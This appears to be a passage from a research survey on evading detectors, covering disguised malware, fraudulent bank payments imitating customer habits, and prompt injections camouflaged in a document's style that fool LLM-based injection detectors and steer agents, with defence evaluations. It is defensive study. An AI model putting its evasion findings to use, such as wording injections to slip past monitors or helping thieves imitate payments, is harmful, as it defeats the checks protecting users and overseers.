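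Transcendent based its measure on distance from the boundary, so it did not penalise large changes in the same way. Suppose most harmless files lie between 1 and 4 units from the boundary, and a heavily altered malicious file lies 10 units from it, on the harmless side. All the known harmless files are closer to the boundary, so they all count as at least as atypical, and the p-value for the harmless class is 1. Almost no known malware lies that far on the harmless side, so the p-value for malware is near 0. Credibility and confidence are both close to their maximum, and Transcendent treats the file as a clear example of a harmless program. CADE might flag the same file because it measures distance from the centre in every direction.

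Altered malware passed both the classifier and Transcendent much more often when Transcendent took its measurements from the classifier's last internal layer instead of an autoencoder. Training had not forced that layer to keep harmless and malicious files far apart, so altered malware could cross over more easily. A detector that uses only this layer also cannot recover distinctions the classifier has already discarded, because of the total variation limit.

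*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) criticises CADE for training its autoencoder separately from the classifier it protects, because the autoencoder may then overlook patterns the classifier depends on. This is a weakness under natural drift, where the detector needs to find the files the classifier will get wrong, but it can be an advantage against an attacker, because changes chosen to mislead the classifier may stand out to a detector that relies on other patterns. It is unsettled which approach is better even for natural drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) compared a rule-based method with two others, including Transcendent, on six malware families and found that no single method was best throughout.

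The fall in joint success is encouraging, but it doesn't show that CADE is safe. An attacker can choose how much to change the malware, so a defender should care about the highest success rate across all sizes of change, not the rate for the largest change. The researchers also planned each attack against either a substitute classifier or a substitute autoencoder, but not both, so the test did not measure the strongest attack on the classifier and CADE together.

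However, they altered feature values and did not build working files. They respected some practical limits, such as allowing only increases and restricting the Bodmas attack to 17 features, but they did not check whether a running program could have the exact values they used. The assumption that an attacker could add any Android component is especially generous. If Pierazzi and colleagues are right, side effects could make the real attacks less successful, and some impossible.

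Defenders often retrain on the files that drift detectors select, which gives attackers another way to attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested an attacker who planted harmless, correctly labelled files in the new training data. These files had the same alterations as the attacker's malware, so that the retrained models would accept the malware too. This worked very well against the classifier alone. Against detectors that used an autoencoder, planting more files could reduce the share of malware that passed both the classifier and the detector. The autoencoder had to keep the planted files distinct to reconstruct them, and there was little room near the centre of the harmless class, so it moved them outwards.

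### Training on disguised malware

A defender can also use adversarial training, which means generating disguised malware and training the classifier on it with the correct labels. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* compared four defences and found that adversarial training was the only one that did not perform worse on malware than on images.

Realistic adversarial examples matter for training malware classifiers, but they are slow to make. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on unrealistic examples, which ignored practical constraints, then attacked them with realistic ones. The training worked well for detecting botnet traffic but gave malware classifiers little or no protection, however many examples the researchers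 added, because the unrealistic examples altered the features in different directions and by smaller amounts than the realistic attacks did. A realistic malware example took 45.3 seconds to make, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one.

Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *How to train your antivirus*, studied a model that a well-known antivirus company uses to classify programs from reports of their behaviour. They found that they could not apply standard adversarial training to the model without adapting it. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, argued that earlier studies had examined factors such as realism in isolation or relied on tests too weak to support general conclusions.

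Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find that hardening helps under some conditions. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that correctly labelled adversarial samples reduced evasion below the baseline on two datasets, while mislabelled ones badly damaged the classifier. A company that collects disguised malware for training therefore needs reliable labels, which are hardest to get for files designed to look harmless. In *REPLICANT* (2026), training on a more varied set of evasive samples protected classifiers better against an attacker they had not trained against. It reduced performance on ordinary files at first, but slightly improved most classifiers' performance as malware changed over the following months. *RoMA* (2025), which trains models to trace malware to its source, says this kind of training usually worsens performance on unaltered files, but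 reports avoiding that loss.

Other parts of a malware detection system may also need hardening, not only the classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that Gmail's malware detection depended partly on a single neural network that identifies file types, and that small changes to a file could make that network misidentify the file's type. A fairly simple defence made the network 75% more robust, even against attackers with a lot of computing power.

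### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, compared retraining with a design that makes added content useless to the attacker. Most malware classifiers in effect add up the evidence for and against a program being malicious. Suppose a suspicious permission is worth 5 points and each ordinary feature is worth −1. Adding six ordinary features brings the score to −1, and the program passes. If the detector uses the largest value instead of the sum, the score can't fall below 5, whatever the attacker adds.

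Their detector, MalSets, applies this idea to Android apps. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers, then keeps the largest number in each position across all the features. It combines these maxima using weights that cannot be negative. If S is the app's set of features and T is anything the attacker adds, then

score(S ∪ T) ≥ score(S)

Such a detector is called monotone. The drawback is that harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour, so an innocent app that shares some features with malware is harder to clear.

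The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Each month, an analyst labelled the 400 apps the detector was least certain about, and the detector learned from them. The strongest attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The researchers used a library from earlier work to calculate how each addition would change an app's features, so they did not test finished apps either.

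The table shows how often previously detected malware evaded the detector after being altered, first when the altered apps were excluded from the retraining data and then when they were included. The F1 scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Evasion, altered apps kept out of retraining | Evasion, altered apps included | F1 without attack | F1 under attack, altered apps included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
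| DREBIN | 100% | 100% | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6 | 32.3 |
| MalSets without the monotone constraint | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1 | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Retraining on altered malware did not reduce evasion of DREBIN, but it cut evasion of DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, by about three quarters. The benefit evidently depends on the classifier's design. Even the best detector had an F1 score below 50 over these 30 months, so natural drift was a serious problem even without an attacker.

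Herzog and colleagues also ran a version closer to Yang, Lie and Papernot's test. The attacker kept altering each app until the detector classified it as harmless with enough confidence not to send it to the analyst. The attacker did not regain its earlier success. Evasion was 20.7% for DRMD. For MalSets without its constraint, evasion remained at 24.5%, but the F1 score fell further, to 30.3. MalSets with the constraint was unaffected.

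The zeros for MalSets follow from the inequality, so even a stronger attacker could not change them using only additions. The constraint lowered the design's F1 score by about a fifth, but under attack MalSets scored higher than any other detector tested. The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove or hide the malicious features, though this is difficult in a program that must keep working. This protection is weaker for text, because an attacker can often reword an instruction without changing its meaning.

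## Fraudulent payments made to resemble a customer's habits

A thief who takes over a bank account can imitate its owner's payments, but the money has to end up somewhere the thief controls. Banks look for such payments with novelty detectors built on the customer's own history and classifiers trained on known fraud.

### How a detector compares a payment with the past

A bank transfer contains only an amount, a time, a recipient and the internet address the order came from. The bank's software combines these with earlier payments to calculate features such as the number of payments in the last hour, the total sent in the last 30 days, the gap between this amount and the customer's average, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before. If a customer has made ten transfers this month, averaging €150, a transfer of €2,500 raises the monthly total from €1,500 to €4,000. The same transfer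 would hardly stand out for a customer who pays a builder €2,500 every week.

*Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes Banksealer, a system built with a large Italian bank. It keeps a local profile of each customer's past payments, a global profile that groups similar customers, and a temporal profile of how payments vary over time. It ranks new payments by how far they depart from these profiles, and analysts check the top of the list. Modelling each customer separately caught more fraud than one model of the whole bank, but took more computing power.

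Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that features based on the owner's past use of the account restrict what a thief can do. The thief can choose the amount and time of a payment, but the recipient is usually new to the customer, and every stolen payment adds to the totals that the detector uses to judge the next one. Smaller payments look more ordinary, but the thief needs more of them to steal the same amount. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) reports that card fraud often begins with small amounts but always includes a sudden change to large ones. A thief who takes only small amounts could avoid that change.

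Fraudsters can control only some fields of a record, and how much this protects a bank depends on which features its detector relies on. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on neural networks by an attacker who knew all their parameters. On a public dataset of online card payments, the attacker produced about 94 valid records that changed the detector's verdict when free to alter every field, but only about four when limited to fields a fraudster could plausibly control. On a dataset of loans, the same kind of restriction gave no protection, because the detector relied on details that borrowers supply themselves.

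In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simple imitation of card payments worked far less often when the attacker could not control the history-based features. On simulated payments, an attacker that learned from each acceptance or refusal made up for this loss against a neural network, but gained very little against a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

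### An attack on six detectors

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes the most detailed public test on bank transfers. A large banking group supplied 548,833 transfers by 53,243 customers from 2012 and 2013, and 470,801 transfers by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. Both sets contained only legitimate transfers, so the researchers worked with bank staff to invent realistic frauds, which made up about 1% of the data. They trained the detectors on the later set up to January and attacked them on the February data. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, roughly as many as a bank's analysts can inspect.

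The attackers trained a substitute detector, used it to screen possible payments and submitted only those it classified as legitimate. All of them could make payments from the victim's account and had at least a month of the victim's payment history. The least informed attacker knew nothing about the bank's detector and practised on older data. Others had the detector's training data, knew which features it used, or knew everything about it.

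The researchers tried 20 payments of €2,500 from each of 80 victims, 10 payments of €10,000 from each of 160, and five payments of €15,000 from each of 320. The table gives the results for the five-payment version, in which the attacker hoped to steal €24 million.

| Detector | Escaped, no knowledge | Escaped, training data known | Escaped, features known | Money stolen, no knowledge | Money stolen, full knowledge |
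|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 62% | 59% | 65% | €8.1m | €7.7m |
| Neural network | 88% | 87% | 93% | €14.0m | €18.2m |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 87% | 83% | 93% | €13.4m | €17.6m |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 98% | 98% | 100% | €16.2m | €23.2m |
| Active learning (novelty detector plus random forest) | 84% | 78% | 90% | €11.8m | €6.6m |
| Banksealer | 75% | 75% | not tested | €11.7m | €5.3m |

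Across all three versions, the share of frauds that escaped detection ranged from 45% to 100%, a wider range than the 60% to 100% in the paper's abstract. Partial knowledge of the detector made little difference, much less than the bank's choice of detector did.

These percentages cover only the payments that the attacker submitted. An attacker with full knowledge could check each payment against an exact copy of the detector, so every submitted payment escaped. But this attacker could submit only 32% of the planned payments against the random forest and 22% against Banksealer, compared with 97% against logistic regression. Having to abandon the rest is why full knowledge sometimes brought in less money. The uninformed attacker submitted about 70% of the planned payments and often got caught. A bank can learn more from the amount a thief can take without risking detection than from the escape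 rate. That amount was a third as large for the random forest as for logistic regression.

Splitting the theft into small payments did not help against the random forest. The uninformed attacker's €2,500 payments escaped detection about as often as the €15,000 ones, but making 20 payments instead of five gave the bank more chances to detect the attack. The bank detected it on 93% of victims with 20 small payments and on 68% with five large ones. The attacker stole an average of about €8,100 per victim with the small payments and €25,300 with the large ones.

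Carminati and colleagues tested no countermeasure, and their attacker practised on data from the same bank, which a real thief would struggle to obtain. Banksealer's results are weak evidence about customer profiles in general, because the researchers kept the bank analysts' settings, under which mainly foreign transactions counted as suspicious. With those settings, Banksealer caught only 11.5% of the invented frauds even before they were disguised. In the 2018 evaluation, it had caught up to 80% of imitated payments at a false-positive rate below 10%, but a rate near 10% would overwhelm analysts who can inspect only 1% of transfers.

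### Training on imitated payments

The same research group later tested a form of adversarial training in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023). They altered legitimate payments to create artificial frauds, then retrained the detector on the ones it missed. Against attackers with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft completely, and in harder cases it cut the stolen amount by 32% to 96%. Against an attacker who knew everything, including the defence, the reduction was 18% to 84%. The active-learning detector benefited less and sometimes got worse.

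The protection also raised false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector, and banks already receive many false alarms because fraud is rare. Defences that look for outliers in the training data achieved little, since these frauds resemble the customer's normal payments. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training helped a neural network on three of four public datasets, while cutting extreme values back to a normal range gave no reliable benefit.

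Retraining a fraud detector can also help the thief, because the bank may include frauds it missed among the legitimate payments the detector learns from. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult for fraudsters to insert enough payments to affect a production system. But Paladini and colleagues simulated an attacker who needed to change the detector's judgement only for particular victims, which takes far fewer payments. Without their defence, simulated attacks by thieves with limited knowledge could last up to two months.

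### Why some customers are easier to imitate

Suppose a simple detector flags any payment more than three standard deviations above a customer's average. Two customers both spend €50 on average, but one has a standard deviation of €5 and the other €40. A thief can spend up to €65 at a time from the first account without being flagged, and up to €170 from the second. More varied spending lets larger fraudulent payments through because the detector treats a wider range of amounts as normal.

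In *FRAUDability* (2023), Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues looked for such differences in about 3.2 million purchases on a shopping site from 2010 to 2012. They inserted simulated frauds into customers' records and measured how much money a substitute detector would let through. They then trained a model to predict this amount, the "fraudability score", from summaries of a customer's past purchases, and tested the predictions against a separate novelty detector.

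When the fraudster picked purchases at random, 24.3% escaped detection in randomly chosen customers' accounts, compared with 38.4% in the 100 accounts with the highest scores. When the fraudster matched the amount to a prediction of the customer's next purchase, the rates were 36.0% and 58.2%. The choice of customer mattered much less for the strongest attack, which already escaped detection 92.8% of the time in randomly chosen customers' accounts.

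High scores correlated with varied purchase amounts, but also with the average amount and the average time between purchases. Doytshman and colleagues give no figures for these correlations. Because the score measured money stolen, it may partly reflect that some customers spend more. Higher spending can't explain the whole effect, since the share of frauds that escaped also rose, but the study did not isolate the effect of varied spending. It also covered only the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases, about 1% of the total, and a bank has much less to compare against when a customer has hardly any history.

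The researchers suggest that companies give high-scoring customers extra authentication, human review or a lower alarm threshold. They did not test this advice. A lower threshold would probably cause more false alarms for these customers, whose legitimate payments vary the most.

### Accounts built up before misuse

A fraudster who opens an account can also create its history. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "account warming" for building up routine-looking activity in an account and misusing it later. Comparing a payment with the account's past is then less useful, because the fraudster chose that past. The detector has to find differences between warmed accounts and legitimate ones.

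Researchers at the payments company Ant International trained a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories. The model saw the older part of a history and had to pick its true continuation from several candidates with similar numbers of payments, amounts and timing. The researchers then trained it further on labelled fraud. In one digital-wallet business, the 0.5% of payments the model ranked riskiest contained 24.6% of the fraud. This fell to 5.6% when the researchers drew the candidates at random, which they think let the model rely on activity levels alone. Activity levels are among the easiest things for a fraudster to copy, so a detector needs finer signals, such as how often an account switches cards or devices.

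Han and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of 2,880 histories that people had annotated. One group contained warmed accounts and legitimate accounts that resembled them. The other contained fraudsters who quickly changed cards or timing to get past controls, and their legitimate lookalikes. The two groups overlapped, but *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), which appears to describe the same histories, calls them "largely separated". Neither paper quantifies the separation, and neither measures how far warmed accounts overlap with legitimate ones, because the plots combine each kind of fraud with its lookalikes.

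The company's live results cover all fraud, not just warmed accounts. For eight weeks, three models scored payments to small merchants without blocking any, so that later reports could reveal fraud. The riskiest 0.5% of payments contained 29.8% of the fraud with the new model and 7.4% with the older XGBoost system. Across the company's businesses, the new model cut the share of payment value that was disputed by 37.7% compared with the older system. These live results are better evidence than a test on invented fraud, but flagging the new model's riskiest 0.5% of payments would still miss about 70% of the fraud against small merchants.

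### Limits, delays and confirmation

Some defences work even when a payment looks normal. A bank can limit how much money leaves an account in a given period. It can delay a payment, perhaps only when the recipient is new, so that the customer has time to object. It can also require the customer to approve the payment on a separate device.

Payment limits restrict how much a thief can steal, however ordinary the payments look. If a bank allows €1,000 a day to new recipients and the customer notices the theft after a week, the thief gets at most €7,000. The attacker in the five-payment test wanted €75,000 from each victim. The same reasoning supports limits on an AI agent's actions. A bank must also prevent a thief who controls the account from raising the limit. Limits do inconvenience customers who have a large legitimate bill to pay.

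Delaying a payment helps only if someone notices the fraud before the delay ends. Of the chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) that Han and colleagues recorded for April and May 2026, 64% arrived within 30 days and 94% within 90. Customers may notice fraud well before the chargeback arrives, so these figures probably understate how much a short delay could help. Still, a hold of a day or two would not stop a theft that the customer discovers on a monthly statement.

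Confirmation can fail if the thief also controls the second channel. Carminati and colleagues' 2018 paper describes malware that infects the customer's phone and steals codes sent by text message, or tricks the customer into entering a code. The 2020 attack assumed that the thief could obtain these codes. Other malware waits for the customer to make a transfer and redirects it, so the customer may approve the theft thinking it is the payment they intended. Confirmation is more useful when a separate, uninfected device shows the recipient and the amount.

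None of these studies compares losses with and without such measures. The 2020 paper offers only indirect evidence. Even an attacker with full knowledge had to give up about two thirds of the planned payments against the random forest, so the detector limited the theft even though it did not catch it.

### How confidentiality weakens the evidence

Banks keep transaction records private, and companies that sell fraud detectors reveal little about how the detectors work. In 2025, Lunghi and colleagues knew of only a handful of studies of deliberate attacks on card-fraud detectors. Ant International's records and the shopping data behind *FRAUDability* are both confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests that used them.

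Privacy measures also limit the data that researchers can share. One of the most widely used public datasets contains 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. Its publishers mathematically scrambled most of the fields, so outsiders cannot tell which ones a fraudster could change. Lunghi and colleagues had to choose at random which fields the attacker could change, and Zeng and colleagues could not check whether an altered record still described a possible payment.

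## Injected text written in the style of the document around it

An injection only has to influence the agent that reads it, so an attacker can word it in many ways. Other disguised attacks are more constrained, since a thief who imitates a customer's payments still needs an account to receive the money, and disguised malware still has to run. *Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) tested how well detectors catch injections that match the vocabulary and tone of the surrounding document.

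### The camouflage detection gap

Pai prepared 45 tasks, 15 each on finance, law and general questions. Each task gave an agent a document of 200 to 400 words and a question about it, such as how risky an investment was. The attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Pai compared blunt injections, which openly ordered the agent to change course or claimed false authority, with camouflaged ones, which promoted the same wrong answer in the document's own style. Pai assumes an attacker who knows the agent's field but not the exact document. In the tests, however, Pai tailored the camouflaged text to the exact document, which requires more knowledge than the assumed attacker has.

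To build the detector, Pai showed a general-purpose language model five labelled examples, three with blunt injections and two clean. The model then had to label each new document as injected or clean, rate its own confidence as low, medium or high, and give a reason. Pai named the resulting measure the camouflage detection gap:

gap = detection rate for blunt injections − detection rate for camouflaged injections

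| Model used as detector | Blunt injections detected | Camouflaged injections detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% | 84 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% | 44 points |

The gap appeared in all three fields and was widest for legal documents (93 points on Llama and 53 on Gemini) and narrowest for financial ones (74 and 29). When Pai compared the two kinds of injection task by task, neither model caught the camouflaged version on any task where it had missed the blunt one.

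A small gap can also mean that a detector misses both kinds of injection. In Pai's test, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 11.1% of the blunt injections and none of the camouflaged ones, a gap of only 11 points. This result provides very little evidence about camouflage, because Llama Guard 3 looks for categories of harmful content such as violence and hate speech, and a misleading stock recommendation belongs to none of them. The test also used stand-in attack texts, because Pai had not saved the originals. Pai first presented the result as confirmation that the blind spot extends to commercial-grade classifiers, but later, in *PARSE* (2026), attributed it to the mismatch of categories.

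### Confident misses

A company might have people review the verdicts its detector is unsure about. That would not have helped here. Llama labelled 118 of its 122 missed injections clean with high confidence, and Gemini did the same with 58 of 60. Reviewing every less confident verdict would have recovered at most four injections on Llama and two on Gemini. Llama was also highly confident about every injection it caught, so its stated confidence carried almost no information. (The paper's counts are off by one, since 122 misses and 14 detections exceed the 135 trials, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

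*Confidently Wrong* reports the same pattern in three trained classifiers. They missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the type. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the classifiers rated the missed attacks at least 99% likely to be harmless on average. A fourth detector, the language model Qwen2.5-7B, was just as confident in its misses.

Some of these misses may still be recoverable. Qwen missed 80.5% of the injections that changed a model's behaviour without containing harmful content, yet its AUROC for them was 0.909 because it usually gave harmless documents even lower scores than the very low ones it gave most of these attacks. Only 0.1% of harmless documents crossed the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with a modest increase in false alarms. It would not have helped much with the three trained classifiers, whose AUROC on the same attacks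 was between 0.42 and 0.63. Pai recorded only three levels of stated confidence, which could hide small differences between attacks and harmless documents. A numerical score from the same models might have separated camouflaged injections from clean text better than their verdicts did.

### Adding camouflaged examples

Pai then tried a simple fix, adding three camouflaged injections, one from each field, to the detector's examples. Gemini's detection rate for camouflaged injections rose from 54.8% to 90.4%, while Llama's rose only from 11.1% to 19.4%. The starting rates differ slightly from those in the first experiment. Both models detected blunt injections about as well as before.

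Pai argues that Gemini learned from three examples that expert-sounding analysis can carry an attacker's conclusion, and that Llama did not. If so, the text contained the information needed to catch most of these injections, but the weaker model could not use it. This is plausible, but two models can't establish a trend, and Pai acknowledges that Llama might do better with more examples. The added examples also came from the same three fields as the test, so Gemini's improvement may not extend to other kinds of document.

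Other tests suggest that Llama 3.1 8B is a poor detector even without deliberate camouflage. When Liu used it to judge tool outputs at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 55.3% of the injections in AgentDojo but only 8.3% in BIPIA. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one carried an injection, usually taken from a real site. Their accuracy figures imply that Llama caught about 11% of the injections in pages supplied as HTML, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97%. Gemini's results are therefore a better guide to how camouflage affects a competent detector, although Gemini 2.0 Flash was more than a year old when Pai tested it.

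More seriously, Pai reports no false-positive rates, either before or after the repair. A detector that has learned to treat expert recommendations as suspicious might also flag genuine ones, which are common in financial and legal documents. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless HTML pages in Chen and colleagues' test. Without a false-positive rate for Gemini, a company can't tell whether the model's 90.4% detection rate would be usable.

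### Whether the camouflaged attacks worked

With no detector in place, camouflage made injections less effective against an agent running on Llama but more effective against one running on Gemini. Camouflaged injections changed the Llama agent's answer in 11.8% of trials, compared with 18.9% for blunt ones. For the Gemini agent, the rates were 65.9% and 55.4%.

An attacker facing a detector needs to escape it and also change the agent's answer. If the two are independent, multiplying the rates gives the share of attempts that do both:

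| Model used as both detector and agent | Blunt injections | Camouflaged injections |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% × 18.9% = 1.2% | 90.3% × 11.8% = 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% × 55.4% = 0% | 44.4% × 65.9% = 29.3% |

By this estimate, camouflage made attacks on Llama about nine times as likely to succeed overall, even though it weakened their effect on the agent. *Confidently Wrong* gives some support for treating whether an injection is detected and whether it works on the agent as independent, because the injections its detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught.

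The success rates changed when Pai (2026) ran the same 45 tasks again in June for *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*. This time, camouflaged injections succeeded less often than blunt ones on Gemini (21.1% compared with 38.9%) and about equally often on Llama (22.2% and 21.1%). A different choice of blunt attack may explain part of the change. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the June study added, resisted all 90 blunt attacks and would have looked immune in a test that used only those, but it gave the attacker's answer in 13 of 90 camouflaged attacks.

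In the May study, Pai also tried having three copies of the agent debate each document before answering. Debate reduced the success rate of camouflaged attacks by 37% on Gemini but multiplied it by 9.9 on Llama. The starting rate used for the Llama figure must be lower than 11.8%, since 9.9 times 11.8% is more than 100%.

All these attacks were meant to lead agents to a wrong conclusion, and the agents used no tools. A biased recommendation looks like the answer the user asked for, so limits on an agent's actions would not stop it. A request to send money or forward a file may be harder to pass off as ordinary analysis, so the detection rates in Pai's experiment may not apply to theft or data leaks.

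### Stronger detectors and harmful actions

No one appears to have published a direct replication on a leading 2026 model. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ran the closest test in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They built 90 cases in simulated office, software-development and marketplace settings. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a buyer in a refund dispute, who tries to change a decision within the user's own task, such as the size of the refund. The user tells the agent which record should settle the decision, so each case has a clear right answer.

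The researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied how the injected text justified it. Some injections stated the outcome the attacker wanted, while others misstated the facts, such as what refund the marketplace had authorised. A detector based on DeepSeek V3.2 read the message or document that carried the injection, but not the user's request. The researchers also rewrote the injections to escape this detector, but so that they could still justify the same harm.

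| Type of injection | Detected as first written | Detected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| States the outcome the attacker wants | 98.9% | 74.3% |
| States a false fact about the current situation | 66.3% | 31.9% |

The detector missed a third of the false statements before anyone tried to evade it. These injections do not need to contain an instruction, and a false statement about a refund can read exactly like a true one. The detector could have done better by comparing the statement with the marketplace's record, but it did not have it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that screening should also check whether a source has the authority to settle the decision.

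They also tested a component of a defence called DRIFT. The component is given the user's request and removes suspicious text from tool outputs. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the injections that stated the attacker's goal, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the current situation or the meaning of something the agent had observed. It deleted legitimate content in fewer than 5% of runs. Across five agent models, it cut the overall attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%, but injections that misstated the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

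Rewriting the injections did not make them more successful against this defence. Across the four models in that comparison, false statements about the current situation succeeded 12.2% of the time as first written and 9.8% after rewriting. The researchers had rewritten them only to escape the DeepSeek detector, so an attacker who also tried to defeat DRIFT and persuade the agent might do better. Still, the result suggests that a fall in detection does not necessarily mean an equal rise in harm.

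For *ARGUS*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 320 attacks that fit the surrounding task and try to trigger actions such as payments to the wrong account. Of these, 28.8% succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. InjecGuard, a trained classifier, reduced this to 12.8% but blocked at least one action in 20% of harmless tasks. It gave the same scores as PIGuard on every input Liu tried.

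The paper's own defence, ARGUS, records which texts led to each proposed action, labels passages that lack support from earlier trusted material, and checks whether the trusted passages alone would justify the action. It also checks that the action stays within the user's request. This approach does not rely on spotting the injection. ARGUS reduced attack success to 3.8%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 92.5% to 87.5%. When attackers rewrote their text with full knowledge of the design, 5.9% of attacks succeeded.

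ARGUS did less well in Zhang and colleagues' independent test. Their adaptation reduced attack success from 17.0% to 9.8%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 95.3% to 78.9%. Checking where an action's support comes from looks promising against camouflage, but a language model still has to decide which passages to trust.

### Marking, repeating and paraphrasing

If a detector can't recognise camouflaged text, the software can change how the agent receives it. Pai's June study of prompting-based defences compared several ways of doing this in 3,510 trials:

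- **Spotlighting** puts markers around the document to label it as untrusted.
- **Sandwiching** repeats the user's task after the document.
- **Paraphrasing** has another model rewrite the document in neutral language before the agent reads it.

Pai also tested combinations of these, as well as Llama Guard 4, which blocks documents it classifies as unsafe. In the table, "success" is the share of camouflaged attacks that worked, and "completed" is the share of all trials, blunt and camouflaged, in which the agent did the user's task.

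| Defence | Haiku: success | Haiku: completed | Llama: success | Llama: completed | Gemini: success | Gemini: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 94.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% | 21.1% | 72.2% |
| Spotlighting | 6.7% | 96.1% | 23.3% | 68.3% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Sandwiching | 8.9% | 95.6% | 22.2% | 75.6% | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 87.2% | 3.3% | 78.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1% | 77.8% | 24.4% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 64.4% |

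Paraphrasing was the only single defence that helped substantially on all three models, and the agents also completed more tasks with it. Pai thinks it works by removing the authoritative phrasing that makes an injected conclusion persuasive, while keeping the facts. Spotlighting and sandwiching leave that phrasing in place.

Llama Guard 4 gave little protection and prevented the agent from completing many tasks. Pai reports "over-refusal" above 90%, but this is the share of failed tasks in which the agent declined to answer, not of all tasks. On Haiku, it amounts to 18 refusals in 90 trials.

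With no defence, financial tasks were the riskiest, and 27% to 33% of camouflaged attacks on them succeeded. Paraphrasing cut this to 6.7% on Haiku, 13.3% on Llama and 3.3% on Gemini. Each rate comes from only 30 trials, so a single success changes it by more than three points. In about two thirds of all the successful attacks that Pai classified, the agent's answer had the same form as a legitimate conclusion, which leaves little for an output check to detect.

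Results for the other two methods vary widely between studies. Markers increased attack success from 28.8% to 34.7% in Weng and colleagues' test, while spotlighting reduced it only from 17.0% to 15.6% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Sandwiching reduced attack success in both tests, to 18.8% in Weng and colleagues' and 10.4% in Zhang and colleagues'. The agent completed no fewer tasks with sandwiching in Zhang and colleagues' test, but in Weng and colleagues' test it completed only 75.0% of harmless tasks, down from 92.5%. A company would have to test these methods on its own agent and tasks before relying on them.

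### PARSE and real documents

Pai's first two studies used short documents written for the experiments. PARSE, also from June 2026, is a new defence and a test on real material. Pai built 122 tasks around extracts of up to 500 words from company filings, US federal regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. A language model wrote the tasks and the camouflaged injections, and nobody checked them by hand.

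PARSE stands for "Provenance-Aware Retrieval Sanitization". Despite the name, it does not use information about who wrote a document or where it came from. It works entirely from the content, in four steps:

1. One model identifies the document's field, while another call scores how strongly the document recommends or instructs. Documents with low scores receive an ordinary paraphrase and skip the remaining steps.
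2. For the rest, a model scores how likely each sentence is to be an injection, given the field, and lists the document's facts.
3. A second model rewrites the most suspicious sentences heavily, rewrites moderately suspicious ones lightly and keeps the others as they are.
4. A final check confirms that the listed facts survived. If any are missing, PARSE tries the rewrite once more.

The agent in this test was Claude Haiku 4.5.

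| Defence | Camouflaged attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 91.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 92.6% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 91.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 64.8% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 86.9% |

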